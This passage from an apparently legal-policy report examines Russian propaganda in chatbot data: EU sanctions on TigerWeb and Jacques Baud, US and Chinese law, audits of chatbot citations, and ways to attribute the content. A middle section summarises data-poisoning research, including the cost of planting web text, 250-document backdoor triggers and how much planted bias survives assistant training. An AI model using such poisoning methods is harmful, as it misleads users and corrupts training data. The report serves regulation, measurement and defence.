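The Council of the EU has since gone further and sanctioned people for their commentary. In December 2025 it put Jacques Baud, a retired Swiss colonel living in Brussels, on the same list as TigerWeb. Its two-sentence statement of reasons describes him as a regular guest on pro-Russian programmes and a "mouthpiece for pro-Russian propaganda", and gives one example of his claims, that Ukraine orchestrated its own invasion to join NATO. Nothing in it suggests that he hid his identity or took orders or money. By contrast, John Mark Dougan's entry in the same decision cites his fake news websites and reports that Russia supported and directed him.

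Baud denies having received "a single cent from Russia", according to Swissinfo's *EU extends sanctions against Jacques Baud*. He cannot freely use his bank accounts, even to collect his pension, and says he cannot leave Belgium. An exemption restored access to his Belgian account from mid-March to the end of June 2026. The Belgian authorities granted another in early October, but he still had no access by mid-month.

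In *EU Sanctions against Jacques Baud and the Crisis of Freedom of Expression* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), the law professor Bernhard Wegener makes the legal case against Baud's listing. Wegener thinks the allegations about Baud's views are at least partly accurate and the views are misleading, but he regards them as protected opinion. The Council says it is punishing Baud's support for Russian government actions, and Wegener objects that it has not publicly explained what connects his views to that support. RT France was under Russian control, and Dmitrii Kiselev, who lost a similar case in 2017, ran a Russian state news agency. Baud has no comparable position. The sanctions also restrict Baud more than they restricted Kiselev, because Baud lives in the EU.

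Wegener complains more broadly that the rules let the Council list anyone who "facilitates" information manipulation, which could describe almost any dissent from EU policy on Russia. Ninon Colneric, a former judge at the EU's Court of Justice, and Alina Miron, a professor of international law, had reached a similar conclusion in a legal opinion in October 2025, two months before the listing. They wrote that the EU "has crossed the Rubicon", as quoted in *Open Letter António Costa, Kaja Kallas*, an appeal to EU leaders by opponents of the sanctions.

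The Council's position has some merit. A former Western officer can make a Kremlin claim sound more credible than any number of machine-translated pages, so a state that wants to influence Europeans has good reason to promote such people. An asset freeze does not forbid Baud to speak, but publishers and broadcasters in the EU are not allowed to pay him, which makes it very hard for him to earn a living as a commentator. If the Council has evidence that Russia directs him, publishing that evidence could answer much of the criticism.

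No court has yet decided whether such a listing is lawful. Baud asked the General Court in March 2026 to annul his, and Swissinfo mentioned no ruling when it reported on the case on 25 October. By then the Council had extended the sanctions to October 2027 and reworded its accusation without explaining why. It now accuses Baud of supporting actions that undermine democracy and threaten a third country, and no longer names Ukraine. Xavier Moreau, a former French officer listed on the same day for nearly identical claims, also went to court. *EU General Court finds Moreau's delisting application is out of time* (Lester, 2026) reports that the judges dismissed his case because he filed it too late. They therefore did not reach the question of free expression.

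The Council has since added more people to its sanctions list. In September 2026 it sanctioned Xenia Fedorova, the former head of RT France, partly for comments in French media such as CNews and Europe 1 after the ban (The Brussels Times, *EU sanctions media figure for Russian manipulation in war narratives*, 2026). On 16 November it sanctioned Social Design Agency, one of the companies behind Doppelgänger, and 24 people who work for it (The Brussels Times, *EU sanctions target Moscow-linked propaganda agency, hacker group*, 2026). The same batch included the military blogger Yuriy Podolyaka and Chay Bowes of RT International (Valente Rasquinho, *AB, Rusya bağlantılı dezenformasyon ve siber faaliyetler nedeniyle 30 kişi*, 2026).

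This mixture makes the sanctions list hard to use for cleaning training data. A developer who excluded everything by listed people would remove CopyCop's fake newspapers, but also the work of a pensioner who publishes under his own name. The Council could help by marking which entries are based on covert or deceptive conduct.

### The American right to receive propaganda

American law gives the sceptics much stronger support. In 1962 Congress told the Post Office to hold back unsealed mail from abroad that officials judged to be "communist political propaganda". The Post Office sent the addressee a card and would destroy the item unless the card was returned within 20 days. Corliss Lamont, a pamphlet publisher, sued instead of returning the card for his copy of the *Peking Review*. The US Supreme Court (1965) struck the law down in *Lamont v. Postmaster General*.

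The Court held only that the government may not make people ask in writing for their mail, because many, such as teachers without secure jobs and people who needed a security clearance, would be afraid to ask for something officials had condemned. In a separate opinion, Justice William Brennan went further and argued that the First Amendment protects a right to receive publications, since there would otherwise be a "barren marketplace of ideas that had only sellers and no buyers". The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Lamont v. Postmaster General* describes the case as the first to recognise that right. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Listeners' Rights in the Time of Propaganda* presents it as protecting Americans' access to the media they choose, even media their government calls dangerous.

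Brennan left open whether foreign propagandists have any rights of their own. The Supreme Court largely settled that in 2020, when it held that foreign organisations operating abroad cannot claim First Amendment rights. TigerWeb therefore has no First Amendment right to publish, but Americans still have a right to read what it publishes. The General Court in Luxembourg, by contrast, treated the audience's right as depending on the broadcaster's.

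A law that barred American developers from collecting pages from Russian state media would probably fail for this reason, because the developer is a willing recipient. A law against training on falsehoods would face a second obstacle. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court refused to treat false statements as unprotected merely because they are false, and overturned the conviction of a man who had lied about winning the Medal of Honor.

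Lamont knew what the *Peking Review* was and who published it. But a chatbot user who asks about a battle and gets a claim from a Pravda page, with no source given, never chose to read Russian propaganda. A rule requiring that users be told where a claim came from would help them choose.

The Supreme Court has avoided deciding how far the government may go to counter hidden foreign influence. In January 2025 it upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market. The government had argued that China might secretly manipulate what users saw, but the Court based its decision on the risk to users' personal data.

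### China's limit on unlawful training data

China has the kind of content-based rule that sceptics fear. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and may not generate false and harmful information or content that incites subversion or damages national unity. They must also use training data from lawful sources and take steps to improve its truthfulness, accuracy, objectivity and diversity.

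A technical document that Chinese standard-setters issued in 2024 quantifies this, and a national standard based on it, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. Under the 2024 text, a developer must sample each source before collecting from it, and may not use the source if more than 5% of the sample is unlawful or harmful. The developer must check again after collection. The prohibited categories include inciting subversion, harming the country's image and discrimination. Developers also may not train on information that China's cybersecurity laws require to be blocked.

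Suppose a developer samples 1,000 pages from a foreign newspaper and finds 51 that Chinese officials would regard as subversive. That exceeds the 5 percent limit, so the developer must reject the whole newspaper, including the 949 pages nobody objects to. But an attacker who planted 250 backdoor documents among a million harmless ones would stay far below the limit. The rule is therefore very effective at excluding unwelcome opinion but offers little protection against a carefully planted backdoor.

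China does not need this rule to deal with the vacuum cleaner maker. Its law against unfair competition already prohibits false commercial promotion, which includes inventing customers, whether the promotion is aimed at shoppers or chatbots.

A duty to make data truthful and accurate sounds harmless in both China and the EU, and the wording can be similar in each. Its effect depends on who decides what is true and whether anyone can appeal. European supporters of new duties could fairly say that nobody is proposing to copy China. The EU has independent courts, and its governments do not have the final say on what is true.

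### Labels, context and rules about behaviour

Those who favour duties reply that the sceptics mostly object to removal, which is only one possible duty. A provider could keep a state outlet's pages available but tell users who controls the outlet. In Case A, it could report the story about conscripts together with the accused government's denial. Users would still see what a foreign state claims, which meets the sceptics' concern about hiding propaganda from people who need to understand it.

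American courts are more likely to uphold labelling requirements than removal requirements. In *Meese v. Keene* (1987), a politician who wanted to show three Canadian films objected that US law classed them as "political propaganda". The Supreme Court upheld the law and distinguished *Lamont*, because the law required disclosure and did not stop anyone from seeing the films. American courts are also more willing to let the government require businesses to disclose plain facts than contested judgements. "Funded by the Russian government" is therefore a legally safer label than "disinformation", and it gives officials less room to punish opinions they dislike.

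In *RT France*, the General Court expressed doubts about warnings. Those doubts are a fair objection, but they concerned continuous television and a measure also meant to put pressure on Moscow. A banner at the edge of a screen is easy to ignore, whereas a chatbot can put the warning in the same sentence as the claim.

Rules about behaviour can restrict even less. Removing duplicates, for example, leaves one copy in the data and doesn't require a developer to judge whether an article is true. If a regulator required developers to exclude covert networks altogether, it could publish its evidence and let site owners appeal, which would answer part of the complaint about secret removals.

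These milder measures work best with retrieval, where the provider knows which page it fetched. If the model learned the conscript story in training, the provider may have no page to label unless it makes the chatbot search first.

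## How much harm has been measured

Sceptics of new duties also say that contamination has done too little damage to justify them. Published figures don't settle the question, because audits have found chatbots repeating Kremlin claims in anywhere from 5% to about 70% of answers. The auditors asked different questions and counted different things. They also could rarely tell whether a chatbot had learned a claim in training or fetched it while answering. Most evidence about training comes from experiments in which researchers plant text themselves, and from searches of public datasets.

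### Getting planted text into a training set

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues estimated that $60 would be enough to poison part of a large dataset. They bought expired domains and worked out how an attacker could time false edits to Wikipedia so that a scheduled copy captured them before volunteers could undo them. They showed that planting material is cheap, but not how it would affect a language model.

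Developers filter what they collect, so much of the planted text may never reach the model. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much would get through if an attacker posted it in website comment sections. They simulated the posting to avoid harming real sites. Of the pages they sampled from Common Crawl, 3.4% had comments. About 72% of the planted comments survived plain-text extraction, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters used for an open dataset. Multiplying the three figures gives about 0.13% of the sampled pages.

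An attacker who picked pages at random would therefore have to try roughly 190,000 of them to get 250 planted documents into the training data. Automated software could do that, although some sites would block it and another developer's filters might be stricter. The Pravda operators run their own sites, so they don't need anyone else's comment section, but their pages still have to pass the filters.

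### What planted text does to a model

For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models of four sizes. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed a fixed percentage of the training data, which would have made large models very hard to poison. For the largest model in this study, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

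This result is a serious warning about backdoors, but it is a poor guide to how well propaganda would work. Hardly anything else in the training data contains the trigger phrase, so nothing contradicts the planted documents. A false story about the war in Ukraine, by contrast, competes with a vast number of other pages about the war. The backdoor also only made the models produce nonsense, and the largest model had 13 billion weights, probably far fewer than the models behind the leading chatbots. In a related test, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor.

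Graf and colleagues tested something closer to propaganda by planting opinions in the training text, such as that Boeing makes better aircraft than Airbus. When the planted text made up 0.1% of the total, their largest model favoured the promoted company in 71.5% of comparisons, up from 52.5% without it. Even at 0.001%, the figure was 63.7%. But developers normally train a model further to make it a safe and helpful assistant, and after that step the planted text raised the figure by only two or three percentage points. The smallest models kept more of the bias. If the pattern continues in much larger models, ordinary assistant training removes a good deal of mild slant, but nobody has run this test on a model as large as those used in commercial chatbots.

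Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before they train on it, a common step that may help propagandists. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the nonsense strings that some attacks depend on but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims.

The closest training experiment to Case B is the *Nature Medicine* study by Alber and colleagues. They found that replacing 0.001% of a model's training text with medical misinformation made harmful answers more likely. The model's scores on standard medical tests stayed the same, so a developer who relied on those tests would not have noticed the problem.

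### State media in training data

Text published by a state does seem to have changed commercial models, though the best evidence concerns China and ordinary state media. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public dataset derived from Common Crawl, for text that the Communist Party's Publicity Department had scripted or that a state-approved news app had carried. They found 3.1 million matching documents, which was 1.64% of the total and about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the share reached almost 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still have kept most of the matching documents.

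Commercial models could complete between 3% and 10% of the phrases most distinctive of this material, which suggests it was in their training data. To test its effect, the researchers further trained Llama 2, an older Meta model, on scripted articles. After training on 6,400 articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to China's government than the original model's in nearly 80% of cases. Other Chinese text had a weaker effect.

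The researchers then looked for the same pattern in commercial models. Human raters compared GPT-3.5's answers to identical questions in Chinese and English, and judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the government in 75.3% of the pairs about China. They were split about evenly on other subjects. Across 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within that country, models' answers in the local language tended to be more favourable to the government where the media were less free. Messing, one of the researchers, later repeated the main tests on current models and found the same patterns. The newer models completed even more of the state phrases.

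Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each of these results could have another explanation, and they could not compare a commercial model with a copy that had never seen state media. Taken together, the results are still persuasive. They believe the influence has so far been unintentional, because Chinese state media write for human readers. Their work is therefore good evidence that a large volume of consistent text can change a model's tone, but it is not evidence that a covert campaign has done so.

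The volume needed depends on the language. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found that state media, including independent public broadcasters such as the BBC, supply 0.2% to 0.6% of the pages in a large English training dataset, but 7.8% in Belarusian and 17.8% in Uyghur. In English, outlets under government control supplied 39% of the state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Much of the recent rise came from independent broadcasters blocking crawlers, which supports the worry that opt-outs make the remaining data worse. Some of the rise comes from the study's use of a 2025 classification that counts Voice of America's parent agency as government-controlled. Under the 2022 classification, the share rose from 33% to 82%.

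### Grooming or data voids

The debate about chatbot answers began with an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites. In early 2025 it tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread. The chatbots repeated the stories in 33.5% of their answers, debunked them in 48.2% and gave no clear verdict in the rest, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*. Lawfare reports that NewsGuard had found a similar repetition rate, 31.75%, in July 2024 for stories from Storm-1516, another Russian operation. Many people took the 2025 audit as proof that LLM grooming worked.

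*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in the *Harvard Misinformation Review*, disputed this. Its researchers put 13 questions to four chatbots in April 2025 and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. The researchers also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions or its scoring rules, and for choosing obscure questions designed to get past the chatbots' safeguards.

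The researchers reasoned that if grooming had worked, chatbots would cite Pravda pages on many subjects. Instead, 14 of the 34 answers that cited Pravda were responses to NewsGuard's questions, and the other 20 were responses to questions about details that appeared only in Pravda stories, such as claims about biological laboratories in Armenia. The study concluded that chatbots cite Pravda when they find no better source, and that Russian operators have not manipulated the models.

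Data voids explain the citations well, but they don't settle the dispute. A chatbot cites pages it has just retrieved, so counting citations cannot show whether Pravda articles also influenced the model in training. A data void can also be a product of manipulation, since the study accepts that people can create voids deliberately. For example, someone who invents the capture of a village creates a subject that no honest page covers. Ridl, a website about Russian politics, also considers the two sets of findings compatible, because false stories do best on obscure topics until somebody rebuts them.

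Data voids also don't explain much of the Russian material that chatbots cite. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, at a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, collected 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants around the 2026 Latvian election. Pravda sites accounted for 1% of the citations of sources that hostile states own or influence. Most of the others went to openly Russian state media and institutions, which appeared most often on well-documented topics. The rate did not rise before the election, although one might expect a rise if someone had been running a campaign to influence the vote.

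### Why the audits disagree

The measured rates probably depend most on the choice of questions. GDI deliberately asked about data voids, and both models it tested repeated contested or false claims in about seven out of ten answers. Greene and Shapiro used software to write 6,000 questions, some from Kremlin propaganda and others from ordinary news about Ukraine, and collected nearly 90,000 answers from five models. Fewer than 10% of the answers to the propaganda questions agreed with the Kremlin's narratives, and the rate was even lower for the ordinary news questions.

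Greene and Shapiro's figures better reflect what most people see when they ask about the war. GDI's figures are more relevant to Case A, because a newly invented story about conscripts is a data void until journalists or the accused government respond. When an audit uses well-known falsehoods, the chatbot can find existing responses to them. Chatbots can therefore do well on average and still have a serious weakness during the first days of a campaign.

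The wording of a question can also make a chatbot more likely to cite Russian sources. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), a report for ISD, tested four chatbots in five languages and found Russian state-attributed sources in 18% of 300 answers. The rate was 11% for neutral questions, such as whether Ukraine was having trouble recruiting soldiers, and 18% for loaded ones, such as when Ukraine would surrender. It reached 24% when the user posed as a journalist and demanded material for a pro-Russian story. Only two links in the test led to the Pravda network. Someone who asks for evidence of a Kremlin claim may get Russian sources from an ordinary search engine too, so the neutral rate is a fairer measure of how often chatbots cite these sources when the question doesn't invite them.

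Auditors also define failure differently. GDI's 70% includes answers that repeated a claim but attributed it to Russia or cast doubt on it. Among the answers that repeated a claim, Mistral's model presented it as true in 48% and Claude in 28%, or about a third and a fifth of all the answers on contested claims. The 16.6% in the Demos audit counts only answers that treated a false story favourably. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) puts the Demos sample at about 3,000 answers.

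A citation is weaker evidence of harm than an endorsement. The answers in the Latvian study were generally factual, although they rarely identified state-owned sources as such. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), an American think tank, reported state-aligned propaganda in 57% of answers about global conflicts, according to AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026). But FDD's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026) covers Qatari, Turkish and Chinese state media as well as Russian, so its figure is not comparable with ISD's.

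Counting citations can also miss propaganda. In *SWARM* (2026), Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues had people label search results in several languages. They found that a list of known propaganda outlets missed most of the pages that supported Russian propaganda, because mainstream sites carried such content too.

The evidence is mixed on whether a retrieved page changes a model's answer. When Li and colleagues gave four older models state media articles about disputed territories, the answers moved towards the claims of the country the articles came from. GDI's small blocklist trial showed no clear effect on the answers.

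Some of the largest differences are between languages. In the Latvian study, 34.6% of the answers in Russian cited sources that hostile states own or influence, against 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. A comparison during the Swedish election found a rate of 20.9% in Russian. ISD found little difference between English, French, German, Italian and Spanish, but did not test Russian. An audit in English may therefore greatly underestimate how often a Russian speaker in Riga sees such sources.

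The 416 answers in the *Harvard Misinformation Review* study came from only 13 questions, and ISD's 300 came from 15 questions in translation. With so few questions, replacing two or three could have changed either result noticeably. In *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* (2026), Greene and Shapiro criticise earlier audits for using few questions and not explaining how they chose them. Their own approach largely solves both problems for Ukraine, though an average over thousands of questions can still hide the few on which a chatbot does badly.

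### Chatbots compared with search engines

A chatbot that sometimes repeats propaganda does additional harm only if its users would otherwise have found more accurate information. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), by the American broadcaster NPR, is unusual in comparing chatbots with search engines. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions about 15 recent Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods to six chatbots and four search engines. Half of the questions assumed that the falsehood was true.

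The chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time. They left falsehoods unchallenged less often than the search engines did. A search engine failed if every relevant link on its first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. The AI summaries above ordinary search results did worse than the links, and Bing's summaries failed to debunk the falsehoods most of the time. Google objected that people rarely ask such questions and that many of the answers marked as failures contained useful context.

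The test was small and only in English, but it weakens the claim that chatbots have made people more exposed to foreign falsehoods. It also gives regulators a reason to look harder at search summaries, which Google users cannot switch off. NPR cites a working paper in which Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich found that AI tools make more errors where questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Wack and other researchers also found that having fact-checking articles in a model's training data may greatly improve its answers. If so, developers who lose access to fact-checkers' websites may also lose one of the better protections against planted claims.

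### What nobody has measured

None of these studies measured whether contaminated answers changed anyone's beliefs. Other researchers have found that chatbots can be persuasive, but that doesn't show that a person who read a planted claim about Ukraine believed it a week later or voted differently. The audits also don't show how many people receive such answers, because the auditors wrote the questions or collected them from elsewhere. Waight and colleagues used real people's questions about Xi Jinping and the Communist Party, but they themselves put the questions to the models. Only the companies know what their users ask and which pages their chatbots fetch in reply.

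No one has traced a change in a commercial model's weights to a particular campaign. DFRLab recovered an RT article from a Meta model, which shows that the model learned the text, but not that its answers became more favorable to Russia. A convincing test would compare two otherwise identical models, one trained with the Pravda pages and one without. Researchers can afford to do this only for small models, and the companies that could do it for large ones haven't published a comparison.

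### What each law would need

Sanctions, domain seizures and copyright claims need no evidence of an effect. The ban on RT and Sputnik doesn't either, because it depends only on whether a chatbot delivers their content. ISD's audit and the Reporters Without Borders tests give examples of chatbots doing so. The average rate at which chatbots agree with the Kremlin is irrelevant to the ban.

The British foreign interference offence depends on what the defendant intended or recklessly risked, and an audit of chatbots cannot establish that. A state that accuses another of unlawful intervention would generally need evidence of coercion, and these studies provide nothing close to it.

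The size of the effect matters much more under the Digital Services Act. OpenAI has to assess foreseeable risks to elections as well as harm that has already happened, and the Latvian and GDI findings are strong enough to require it to examine Russian-language answers and data voids. Its countermeasures must also be proportionate. The low rates Greene and Shapiro found make broad restrictions on everything ChatGPT retrieves about Ukraine hard to defend, but they don't count against labelling state media in Russian-language answers or warning users when only obscure sites report an event.

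The evidence for training duties is more uneven. Souly and colleagues give regulators good reason to demand precautions against backdoors, which the AI Act will require for high-risk systems. For slanted text, the main evidence for a duty on general chatbot developers is Waight and colleagues' study. It concerns material that a state published for human readers and that mostly reached the dataset through sites no blocklist would name. This evidence could justify asking developers to test their models for such effects in each language, but it does not yet justify a legal requirement to remove the text.

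In Case B, the medical experiment could help show that the provider should have foreseen poisoned advice. But an average rate from an audit cannot establish why a chatbot gave this particular reader the dose it did.

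## How attribution could work

Attribution means showing who is behind an act, to the standard of proof that a legal step requires. A contamination case can involve proving three links: from a website to the people who run it, from those people to a state, and from a chatbot's answer back to the planted text. Few remedies require all three. The EU sanctioned TigerWeb without tracing any chatbot's answer, and the injured reader in Case B could sue a chatbot provider without knowing who planted the dose. But a government seeking compensation from another state for what chatbots told its citizens would have to prove every link.

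### From the websites to TigerWeb

VIGINUM first showed that the Pravda sites belonged together, then tried to identify who ran them. The five Western sites it examined had the same page code and the same IP address, the number that identifies a server on the internet. Another 41 sites, aimed at Russian speakers in Ukraine, had code containing "ZOV", three letters that Russian forces painted on their vehicles during the invasion. These sites had neighbouring IP addresses and the same browser-tab icon as the Western sites. VIGINUM concluded "with a high degree of confidence" that both groups ran on the same infrastructure.

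Each of these clues is weak on its own. Anyone can copy a page template or an icon, and hosting companies put many customers on one server. Smith, Pamment and colleagues (2026), in *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations*, found that the website of the Foundation to Battle Injustice shared its IP address with about 1,700 others. Neighbouring addresses are even weaker evidence, particularly at a large host such as Reg.ru, which the Pravda sites used. The clues are convincing together because separate owners would rarely share a server, page code and an icon by chance.

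When ISD traced RT's replacement websites, it counted a site only if at least two technical clues matched. One clue was a shared Google Analytics number, which identifies the account that receives a site's visitor statistics. This is better evidence than a shared server because a site's owner has little reason to send those statistics to a stranger.

Registration times also help with attribution. On 29 November 2018 somebody registered 30 of the network's domains within a few minutes, which suggests one buyer using software. Publication times are less useful. The French site's Telegram channel posted at every hour of the day, so its operators had probably automated it, but many other operators automate their channels too.

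None of this identifies anyone. VIGINUM found the link to TigerWeb in archived copies of the network's older local news sites. Copies from 2016 carried TigerWeb's logo beside the Russian for "development and technical support", and some from 2014 gave an email address belonging to Shevchenko. A page on TigerWeb's own website also mentioned one of the 41 wartime sites. The archived copies are the best evidence in the case because they were made years before the network attracted attention, when nobody had an obvious reason to frame a small web company in Crimea.

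Evidence that a company developed and supported a website doesn't establish who decided what to publish, since the company may have left that to its customer. VIGINUM concluded that TigerWeb also administered the Pravda network's sites, and DFRLab's *Russia's so-called "Pravda" network expands worldwide* (2025), a joint investigation with CheckFirst, linked the enlarged network to the same company. These findings show who kept the sites running, but not who chose a particular article.

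### From TigerWeb to the Russian state

The main rules on when a state is responsible for someone's conduct are in the articles on state responsibility by the International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts treat the ones relevant here as existing law.

Under Article 4, anything a state organ does in its official role is an act of the state. An organ can be any part of government, from a ministry to an intelligence service. If Russian military intelligence officers published planted pages as part of their work, Russia would be responsible, even if the officers had exceeded their orders. TigerWeb is a private company, so a claim against Russia would probably have to rely on a different article.

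Article 8 covers private people who act on a state's instructions, or under its direction or control, "in carrying out the conduct". The International Court of Justice set the standard for control in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The United States had armed and financed the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. The Court held the United States responsible for its own support, but not for the contras' abuses in general, because Nicaragua had not shown that the United States had effective control of the operations in which they occurred. By the same reasoning, an accuser who wanted to attribute the Pravda articles to Russia would have to show that Russian officials ordered or controlled the campaign in question, not only that Russia paid TigerWeb's bills.

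The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a looser test in *Tadić*, "overall control", which a state has if it finances and equips an armed group and also helps plan and supervise its operations. But that tribunal was judging individuals, and in 2007 the International Court of Justice kept the stricter test for states.

The legal scholar Kubo Mačák argues that Article 8 contains three separate tests: instructions, direction and control. On that reading, a single document in which an official told TigerWeb to flood the web with certain claims could be enough for attribution, even if nobody supervised the work afterwards. TigerWeb's contract with its unknown client may therefore be the most valuable evidence that investigators lack.

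A state is also responsible under Article 11 for conduct that it "acknowledges and adopts" as its own. Iran did this in 1979, when its leaders approved the seizure of the US embassy in Tehran by militants and decided to continue the occupation. A Russian official who merely praised a Pravda article would not be adopting it, and a state that uses a contractor to hide its role is unlikely to claim the work.

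VIGINUM has much less evidence of the Russian state's involvement than of TigerWeb's. It found that 304 automated accounts linked to Doppelgänger had shared six links to Pravda articles. This shows that Doppelgänger's operators found the articles useful, but not that they ordered them. VIGINUM also noticed that TigerWeb and Inforos, the network that the United States attributes to Russian military intelligence, both created few sites between the end of 2013 and the end of 2018. But it offers an ordinary explanation for TigerWeb's pause, that Shevchenko had taken another job and was then setting up the company.

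EUvsDisinfo cites VIGINUM's investigation but makes a stronger claim, that "the Kremlin actively interferes in the information space". It does not identify TigerWeb's client or add evidence of an order.

Smith and colleagues express this kind of uncertainty on a scale that runs from operations a state ignores to those its own staff carry out. They estimated a probability of at least 80% that Russia had "shaped" or "coordinated" a campaign accusing Ukraine's leaders of corruption, although they had no contracts or payment records. A state "shapes" a campaign by giving it some support, such as informal coordination, which would not meet the *Nicaragua* test. Their reasoning is also partly circular, because they selected messages partly for matching Kremlin narratives and then counted the match as evidence of Russian involvement.

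### The EU's reasons for listing Shevchenko and Dougan

The sanctions entries do not supply the missing evidence. The Council of the EU briefly describes Shevchenko's company and its sites, and from that description concludes that he is implementing and supporting policies "attributable to the Government of the Russian Federation". The entry mentions no order, payment or contact with an official, so the conclusion rests on what the sites publish and whom they target.

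Dougan's entry comes closer to meeting Article 8. The Council of the EU cites reports that link him to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, and to a Moscow think tank, the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, "suggesting he receives Russian support and direction". But the Council states only that he is "publicly accused" of running CopyCop, and it does not connect the direction to any particular site or story. The US Treasury was more specific in December 2024, announcing that the GRU had directed and funded the think tank and helped pay for a server and at least 100 websites.

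The Council was more precise about Aleksey Shavrov, a GRU officer listed in the same decision as Shevchenko. It says that Shavrov instructed an associate, Natallia Sudliankova, to spread certain messages through the media, and that he paid for the work. If the Council can prove this, it has the kind of evidence that Article 8 requires.

The vaguer entries may still be lawful, because the sanctions rules require only that the policy be attributable to Russia and that the listed person support it. A government therefore could not use TigerWeb's listing to prove that Russia was responsible for the Pravda sites.

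### From an answer back to the planted text

When a chatbot searches the web, its provider can log the search terms, the pages it fetched and the text it passed to the model. An outsider can sometimes trace the material to its source from the citation alone. Maristany de las Casas found ChatGPT citing an Azerbaijani website's copy of an RT article about alleged Ukrainian war crimes, in answers to questions in Italian, Spanish and German.

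A log shows which pages the model was given, but not whether they changed its answer. The provider can test that by asking the question again without the pages. Suppose it asks about the conscripts in Case A 100 times with the planted pages and 100 times without them. If the chatbot repeats the story in 80 answers with the pages and 5 without, the pages explain most of the problem. The test costs little to run, but the provider must have kept the log and the same version of the model. The result may also be unclear, as it was in GDI's small blocklist trial.

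Training leaves no direct record of why a model gave an answer. The simplest way to look for an answer's source is to search the training data for the same wording. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, does this for the institute's own open models, searching trillions of words within seconds for passages that exactly match part of an answer. It can't search the training data of most commercial models, which their developers keep secret, and it misses claims that the model has reworded. OLMoTrace's developers also warn that a match does not show that the passage caused the answer.

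Influence methods try to measure whether a page caused an answer, by estimating how training on the page changed the model's weights and whether that change made the answer more likely. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues applied such a method to a model with 8 billion weights, searching a training text of 160 billion tokens (words or parts of words). An ordinary text search was better at finding passages that stated a given fact, but the passages their method chose had more effect on the model's answers. A page that states a claim is therefore not necessarily the one the model learned it from. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on nearly a hundred times as much text, so tracing its answers this way would be far more expensive.

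Flooding makes attribution harder. If a thousand pages repeat the same claim, removing any one of them from the training data changes the model very little, so each page seems to have had no influence. An investigator would have to test the pages as a group, and would need something like VIGINUM's list of sites to know which pages to include. Even then, a model that recites an RT article may have learned it from RT's own site, from a Pravda copy or from both, so TigerWeb could plausibly argue that its copy made no difference.

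Even Waight and colleagues' study of Chinese state media did not show which article led to a particular answer. Statistical tests of what a model was trained on are not a reliable substitute, because PoisonedParrot caused them to give wrong results. Retraining a large model without the suspect pages is rarely affordable.

Case A would be easier to trace if the contractor had invented a distinctive detail, such as a code name for the secret agreement. If no earlier page contained that name, a chatbot that used it almost certainly got it from the campaign or from someone repeating it.

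### Case A under five standards of proof

| Type of case | Standard of proof | Links needed against the contractor or state |
|---|---|---|
| UK sanctions | Reasonable grounds to suspect | Website to operator, plus involvement in a listed activity |
| EU sanctions | A sufficiently solid factual basis | Website to operator, plus support for a Russian policy |
| Civil claim (England, US) | More likely than not | Website to operator |
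| Criminal trial (England, US) | Beyond reasonable doubt | Website to a particular person |
| Claim between states | Varies, up to "fully conclusive" for the gravest charges | Website to operator, and operator to state |

Suppose the state in Case A is Russia, the foreign war is the war in Ukraine, and investigators have the same kind of evidence against the contractor that VIGINUM had against TigerWeb.

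British sanctions would be the easiest to obtain. CIMA's *Financial Sanctions* (2026), a circular from the Cayman Islands' financial regulator, reproduces a British notice of 11 May. The notice lists more than 30 employees of Social Design Agency, including a translator and three caricaturists. It gives little more than a job title as the reason for listing each person, and in two entries that title differs from the one given elsewhere in the entry. The British government could list the contractor in Case A on similar grounds.

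The EU's standard comes from the Court of Justice's 2013 judgment in *Kadi*. If the target goes to court, the Council must produce evidence for its reasons, and the judges check whether at least one reason is well enough supported to justify the listing. The evidence can include press reports and other public sources. Technical evidence like VIGINUM's would probably satisfy the judges about who ran the sites. The Council would find it harder to show that the contractor was supporting Russian policy, particularly if the contractor had written the story and copied nothing from Russian state media. But the case against a covert network that spreads a false story about the war is stronger than the case against a commentator who gives opinions under his own name, so the listing would probably survive.

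No one could bring a civil claim unless the story defamed someone, such as a minister. The minister could sue the contractor without proving any link to Russia, or sue the chatbot provider over its answer without tracing the answer to a planted page.

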